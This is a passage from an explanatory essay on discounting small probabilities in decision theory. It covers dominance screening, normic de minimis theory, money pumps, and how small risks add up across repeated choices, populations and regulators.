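Tail discounting still avoids some fanatical verdicts, because it lets a donor reject Charity Z when no comparably good outcome is otherwise in prospect. It offers less protection in ethics, where an outcome may include everything of value in the universe. Anyone who thinks that, whatever she does, there is a fair chance of an enormous number of happy lives is in the same position as the Pascal who believes in an afterlife.

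### Removing dominated options first

A simpler response is to treat dominance as a separate requirement. The discounter first crosses out every option that another available option dominates, then applies her rule to the rest. In Kosonen's example, the discounter crosses out A and chooses B. Monton has proposed supplementing discounting with dominance. Kosonen thinks this screening looks ad hoc, though she allows that some people may accept the added complexity to get better verdicts.

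Adding a third option, C, that pays $5.02 for certain reveals a more serious defect in the screening. The discounter prefers B to A because B dominates A. C neither dominates nor is dominated by A or B, so she compares their scores. She prefers A to C, by 5.05 to 5.02, and C to B, by 5.02 to 5, so her preferences form a cycle.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that dominance also doesn't help when one option *almost* dominates another. Suppose A pays one cent in state 4 instead of nothing. B no longer dominates A, so the discounter doesn't rule A out, and she prefers A because it scores higher. She therefore gives up a 1% chance of an extra $90 for a 49% chance of an extra cent.

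### States with a probability of zero

Monton also replies that expected utility theory itself violates statewise dominance. A possible state can have a probability of zero, such as a dart hitting one particular point on Kosonen's dartboard. Peter Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard decision theory corrected*, considers a prospect that pays $1 million if any of a thousand such states comes about. Its expected value is zero, the same as that of a prospect that pays nothing in any state, even though it dominates that prospect. Kosonen agrees that the standard versions of expected utility theory violate dominance in cases like this.

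Expected utility theory can also violate dominance, but naive discounting's violations are more serious. Removing a state with a probability of zero leaves the other probabilities unchanged, so an option never has a lower expected utility than one it dominates. At worst the two tie, and a tie-breaker can decide between them. Naive discounting can rank the dominated option strictly higher, even when the states it ignores have a positive probability. Vallentyne also treats the zero-probability case as a reason to correct the standard theory, so the case gives little reason to accept more violations.

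### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, keeps a threshold but doesn't set it by probability. He proposes that we may ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning they would need a great deal of special explanation, given our evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have held the bus up. If an opponent at poker gets a better hand, that may be bad luck but needs no special explanation.

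On Martin Smith's view, abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. If a house might contain either of two kinds of asbestos, finding one or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind. So if a possibility can't be ignored, dividing it more finely never makes every part ignorable.

Probability still determines how much weight each remaining state receives. Martin Smith also permits people to consider every state and maximise ordinary expected utility, so his theory never requires anyone to ignore a risk.

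Part of the theory's appeal is that it accommodates two common moral views. Many people think that preventing mild headaches, however many, could never justify killing someone, yet they would drive to the pharmacy to buy a friend some painkillers. Expected utility theory can capture the first view only by treating a death as infinitely bad, at least if every headache is equally bad. Any chance of a fatal accident would then rule out the drive. If they may ignore that chance, as this theory allows, they can hold both views. The theory helps less with the St Petersburg game, because 50 tails in a row from a fair coin need no more explanation than any other sequence of 50 flips.

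Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers the three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised to this theory.

The first is the paint case again, with state 3 now abnormal instead of improbable. Martin Smith says one could accept the result, because if it is legitimate to ignore state 3, it is legitimate to treat the paints as equivalent. He also suggests using expected utility to break ties. This works better for him than it did in Kosonen's example, because he removes the same abnormal states from every option, so an option that dominates another can tie with it but never rank below it. But as with the pink vaccine dose, a saving of one cent would still let the analyst choose the risky paint.

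The second objection is that the theory lets people ignore risks they could easily deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are departures from normal bodily function, and doctors can treat them effectively. Martin Smith replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. Once a patient has the symptoms of a disease, it may take more explaining if she doesn't have it than if she does.

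Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this reply and pointed to Lyme disease, which may cause no identifiable symptoms at first. Martin Smith imagines booking a trip abroad and wondering whether he has early Lyme disease. With no rash, fever or known tick bite, he thinks he is permitted to ignore the possibility, and that seems right. But the objection was about risks that can be reduced cheaply, and his example includes no cheap way to reduce this one. If a reliable test cost a few cents, the theory would still permit him to refuse it without weighing its benefits.

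The third objection is that the worst possibilities are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon is a radioactive gas that some building materials release, usually in tiny amounts. Very high levels are more unusual and more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the theory seems to let builders ignore the levels that matter most. Martin Smith answers that a high reading does not need special explanation just because the average is low. It would need one if the materials had already passed thorough tests, and a builder might then reasonably ignore the possibility.

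He accepts the more general point that his theory can allow people to ignore extremely severe outcomes, but he thinks it should allow this. He describes a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The route to the nearer and cheaper one passes some diplomatic buildings, so it carries a slightly higher chance that she will collide with an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. If she counts that possibility, it may outweigh distance and price, and she would then choose the worse shop.

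Ignoring it does seem sensible there. But the severity of an outcome doesn't affect whether it counts as abnormal. So even if hitting someone would detonate every nuclear warhead in the world, Martin Smith's theory permits the driver to ignore the chance that she will hit someone, though it doesn't require her to.

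## Small risks that add up over many choices

The chance that a driver hits someone on any single trip is small, but the chance that she does so at least once over a lifetime of driving is far larger. If she ignores the risk on each trip because it is small, she never considers her lifetime risk.

### A penny for each risk

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs argues that Nicholas Smith's view permits people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards, unless they give up reasoning by dominance. The simplest reconstruction of an argument for this conclusion uses a series of offers. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, and a stranger repeatedly offers her a penny to run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

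1. She may ignore any possibility whose probability is below her threshold.
2. The chance that this offer kills her is below the threshold, so she may ignore it.
3. In every state that she still considers, accepting leaves her a penny better off.
4. By dominance, an option that is better in every state under consideration is the better option, so she should accept.
5. Every later offer is just like the first, and the risks are independent, so the same reasoning applies for as long as she lives.

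Her chance of surviving a million acceptances is 0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37%, so she has run a 63% risk of death for at most $10,000. With five million offers the risk is above 99%, and the argument still works if each offer pays a hundredth of a cent.

Without the fourth step, she could say that she may ignore the risk and may also refuse the penny. But if she ignores the risk, she is refusing an option that is better in every state she considers. She can avoid this by counting the risk, which Nicholas Smith allows. The trouble is that he also seems to allow her to ignore it.

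How widely the argument applies depends on the threshold. On Wilkinson's reading, Nicholas Smith would always count the death here, because each offer has only two outcomes. Monton would also count a one-in-a-million risk, because his threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. The argument would apply to him only if the stranger offered a much smaller risk, say 1 in 4 quadrillion, and at one offer a second the total risk would take about 127 million years to reach 63%. The argument is a much bigger problem for Buffon, whose threshold is 1 in 10,000. Someone who takes a new risk of just under 1 in 10,000 every day has about a 63% chance of dying from one of them within 28 years.

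Chances of gain can shrink in a similar way. Kosonen describes a discounter with a threshold just under 1%. Someone offers her a 1% chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise, and she accepts. If she wins, she can exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If she wins again, she can exchange the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. Each exchange has a higher expected value than the prize she gives up, and none of the 1% chances is below her threshold. But this is what she gets by accepting them all:

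| Final result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Loses 1 cent | 99% |
| Loses $10 | 0.99% |
| Loses $10,000 | 0.0099% |
| Gains $10 million | 0.0001% |

She has taken a one-in-a-million long shot, which her threshold should have ruled out.

### Which choices belong together

Nicholas Smith and Monton reply that a person must judge similar choices together. A million penny offers, taken as a single choice, carry a 63% risk of death, which is above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. The three exchanges, taken as a single plan, give a one-in-a-million chance of ending up ahead, so the discounter turns them down.

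People already judge some choices together. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is roughly one in a million, and the risk over one mile is roughly one in a billion. A driver who judged each mile separately could decide every time that her seatbelt was not worth fastening, even if she would have fastened it when considering the trip as a whole. It makes more sense to decide once for the whole trip.

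It is hard to say how large a group of choices should be. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk of ten penny offers is just below the threshold and the risk of eleven is above it. So whether she may ignore the risk in the first offer depends on whether she will receive an eleventh, which she may not know. It is also unclear what makes choices similar. Tomorrow's offer might come from somebody else, pay two pennies, or carry a risk of blindness instead of death.

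Sorting risks into kinds doesn't solve the problem either. If a person divides the risks in her life into 100,000 kinds and ignores a risk of just under 1 in 100,000 in each, the chance that at least one of them happens is again about 63%. To keep the total risk she ignores small, she has to put them all into one group. But her chance of dying early from any cause is already far above the threshold, so she can't ignore an offer that adds to it.

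Under this reply, discounting therefore no longer applies to ordinary risks of death. It applies only to outcomes that stay improbable over a whole lifetime, such as the mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days. That may be all Monton wants, but it covers far fewer cases than the everyday habit of ignoring small risks, which made discounting attractive.

Thinking about long series of choices can also support maximising expected value directly. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected moral value, once they consider the larger series to which each decision belongs. If the series should guide each choice, these people should maximise expected value each time. Like the long-run argument for expected utility, this argument is less persuasive for very small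 probabilities.

### How combining gambles hides a risk

Judging choices together raises the probability of a bad outcome when someone runs the same risk repeatedly. It can also lower that probability if the risky choice arises only by chance. Discounters then violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, if X is better than Y, then some chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.

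Kosonen gives an example with three prospects. A pays nothing for certain, B is an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1 million, and C pays $1 for certain. A and B are each mixed with C, so that one mixture has a 2% chance of giving A, the other has a 2% chance of giving B, and both have a 98% chance of giving C. The scores below use capping, which treats extreme gains and losses as smaller ones, with a threshold of 2%.

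| | Gain $1 | Nothing | Lose $1 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 50% | −499,999.50 |
| A mixed with C | 98% | 2% | 0 | 0.98 |
| B mixed with C | 99% | 0 | 1% | 0.99 |

On its own, A is far better than B. But mixing B with C cuts B's chance of a loss from 50% to 1%, which is below the threshold, so the discounter ignores the loss and prefers the mixture that contains B. She would prefer it even if the loss were a billion dollars. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1% gives the same ranking. Without discounting, the mixture of B and C is worth about −$9,999.

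Pruss (2023) describes the same oddity in a blog post, in which a discounter ought to refuse a deal but ought to accept it when she has only a tiny probability of getting it. He argues that even the smoother version of discounting has this problem as long as it ignores some probabilities and gives weight to larger ones.

A trader can exploit the reversal with what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain than if she had refused them all. Kosonen's works as follows:

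1. The discounter holds the mixture of B and C. A random event with a probability of 2% will decide whether she gets B.
2. If she gets B, the trader will let her swap it for A. She knows that she would accept, because nothing is better than an even chance of losing $1 million.
3. If she does nothing now, she therefore effectively holds the mixture of A and C, which scores 0.98.
4. For half a cent, the trader will withdraw the future swap. She would then have the mixture of B and C, less half a cent, which scores about 0.985.
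5. She pays.

If she had refused both trades, she would have kept the same mixture and been half a cent richer in every state. She has also paid to give up her only way of avoiding B.

Judging the two choices together doesn't help her. The best overall plan by her own scores is to refuse both trades and keep the mixture at 0.99. To carry out that plan, she has to keep B if the event occurs, even though she could walk away without losing anything. Sticking to an earlier plan like this is called resolute choice. It saves her half a cent but leaves her with an even chance of losing $1 million.

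The odds can be worse than even. Suppose B has a 99% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of gaining $1. The overall chance of a loss is then 1.98%, which she still ignores, so her plan scores 0.9802 against 0.98 for the alternative. If the event occurs, she must keep a gamble that will almost certainly lose her $1 million.

A defender of resolute choice can reply that its purpose is to permit choices that would look unreasonable outside a plan. Kosonen thinks even a resolute person could not reasonably make this choice. She acknowledges the complaint that calling the commitment irrational merely restates the claim that the discounter should not have preferred the mixture. Still, a plan is a poor defence of the discounter's preferences if she is glad to have it only while its bad branch remains unlikely.

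With a very low threshold, this version of the example is more remote, but she can still be exploited. Suppose her threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, and B pays $1 but has a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of an enormous loss. She counts that loss when she considers B alone. But she ignores it in a mixture with a 40% chance of B, so she would pay almost 40 cents to keep the mixture. Resolute choice looks much better here because it commits her only to a 1-in-a-quadrillion risk.

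She could avoid Kosonen's pump by considering only the trade in front of her. She would then see no reason to pay for the mixture she already holds. But a trader could exploit this policy too. Suppose her threshold is 2% and she has a 1.5% chance of winning $1,000. She ignores that chance, so she pays $1 to exchange it for a 3% chance of $100. If she wins the $100, the trader offers her an even chance of $1,000 instead, and she accepts. Overall, she has the same 1.5% chance of $1,000 that she started with, but she has spent $1.

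She might refuse to pay for anything she could keep for free. Kosonen replies that a trader can get around this policy by changing the probabilities very slightly, so that what he sells is no longer exactly what she already has.

Another possible defence is that the discounter never had the option of keeping her mixture, because she knew she would accept the later swap. Kosonen answers that this does not excuse her, because the swap and the payment both result from the preferences being criticised. People with different preferences could have kept the mixture and the half cent.

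People who maximise expected utility without an upper bound on utility also face this sort of problem. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that people whose preferences give rise to the St Petersburg paradox violate a version of Independence that covers infinitely many possibilities. Kosonen notes that they are vulnerable to money pumps too. Discounters, however, get into trouble with only a few finite prizes.

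### Risks spread over many people

Small risks can also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, and everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 100,000 people, and the falling bullet has a 90% chance of hitting one of them, with everyone equally at risk. Each person's risk is 9 in a million. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, each person judges that the shot improves her own prospects.

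The *ex ante* Pareto principle says that a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall. Combined with discounting, it implies that the person should fire, despite the 90% chance that the bullet hurts someone in the crowd. The discounter can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the principle and considering the risk to the crowd as a whole. But she then has to oppose a shot that, by her own theory, improves each person's prospects.

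Small chances can add up across choices made by different people. Kosonen describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a 5-in-a-million chance of success and a small cost to use. If every operator tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. If every operator ignores her own chance, nobody tries, and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

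The operators could avoid disaster by considering what they can achieve together. But then whether each operator should act depends on how many other systems exist, even if she can't influence them. If hers were the only system, she would ignore the same 5-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid and do nothing. An operator who maximised expected utility would try to stop it in both cases, provided the sacrifice was small enough.

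Lundgren and Stefánsson use this difficulty to pose a dilemma for the de minimis principle. They first argue that the threshold must depend on how many people bear the risk. A 1-in-10,000 risk of death might seem negligible in a community of 100, where the expected number of deaths is 0.01. A lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion seems negligible to almost everybody, but in a population of 10<sup>20</sup>, about 100 million people would die from it.

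Suppose regulators may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it falls on no more than 100,000 people. A new chemical exposes everyone in a country of 10 million to that risk, and the country is divided into 100 districts of 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths in each district is 0.1, so each district's regulator ignores the chemical. Because they all apply the principle locally, they ignore a chemical that is expected to kill ten people across the country. The chance that it kills at least one person is above 99.99%.

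A regulator could instead apply the principle to the whole population over time. She would then have to consider everyone the chemical might affect, now and in the future, along with other chemicals that people are likely to introduce. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary decision makers can't do this, and that even a perfectly rational one couldn't if her predictions were imperfect. If regulators may choose either approach, they can reach contradictory verdicts on the same chemical.

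The risk analyst Terje Aven and his co-author Seif later defended the de minimis principle, and a 2022 rejoinder discussed the idea of a knowledge threshold. One natural version would let regulators ignore a small probability only when strong evidence supports it. This makes sense as a precaution, because the same probability can rest on different evidence. A person might give heads a probability of one half because she knows a coin is fair, or because she knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. But good evidence doesn't stop risks from adding up. Even if the districts knew for sure that each person's risk was one in a million, somebody would still almost certainly die. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued in their 2020 paper that their objections apply at every level of certainty for which someone sets a threshold.

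In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested a more modest role for such cutoffs. He argued that if anything justifies them, it is the limited rationality of decision makers, since a cutoff might save enough time and effort to make up for its mistakes. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a regulator who has to survey every risk to the whole population saves no effort. They add that Adler found no justification for any particular version of the principle.

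Their reply may set too high a standard for the regulator, who could work with rough upper limits instead of knowing exactly what each hazard will do. If she expects no more than 1,000 hazards and 10 million people, ignoring individual risks below 1 in a trillion keeps the total expected deaths from those risks below 0.01. But this cutoff is a shortcut based on an estimate of the total harm, and it doesn't justify treating a small probability as zero when a precaution costs almost nothing.
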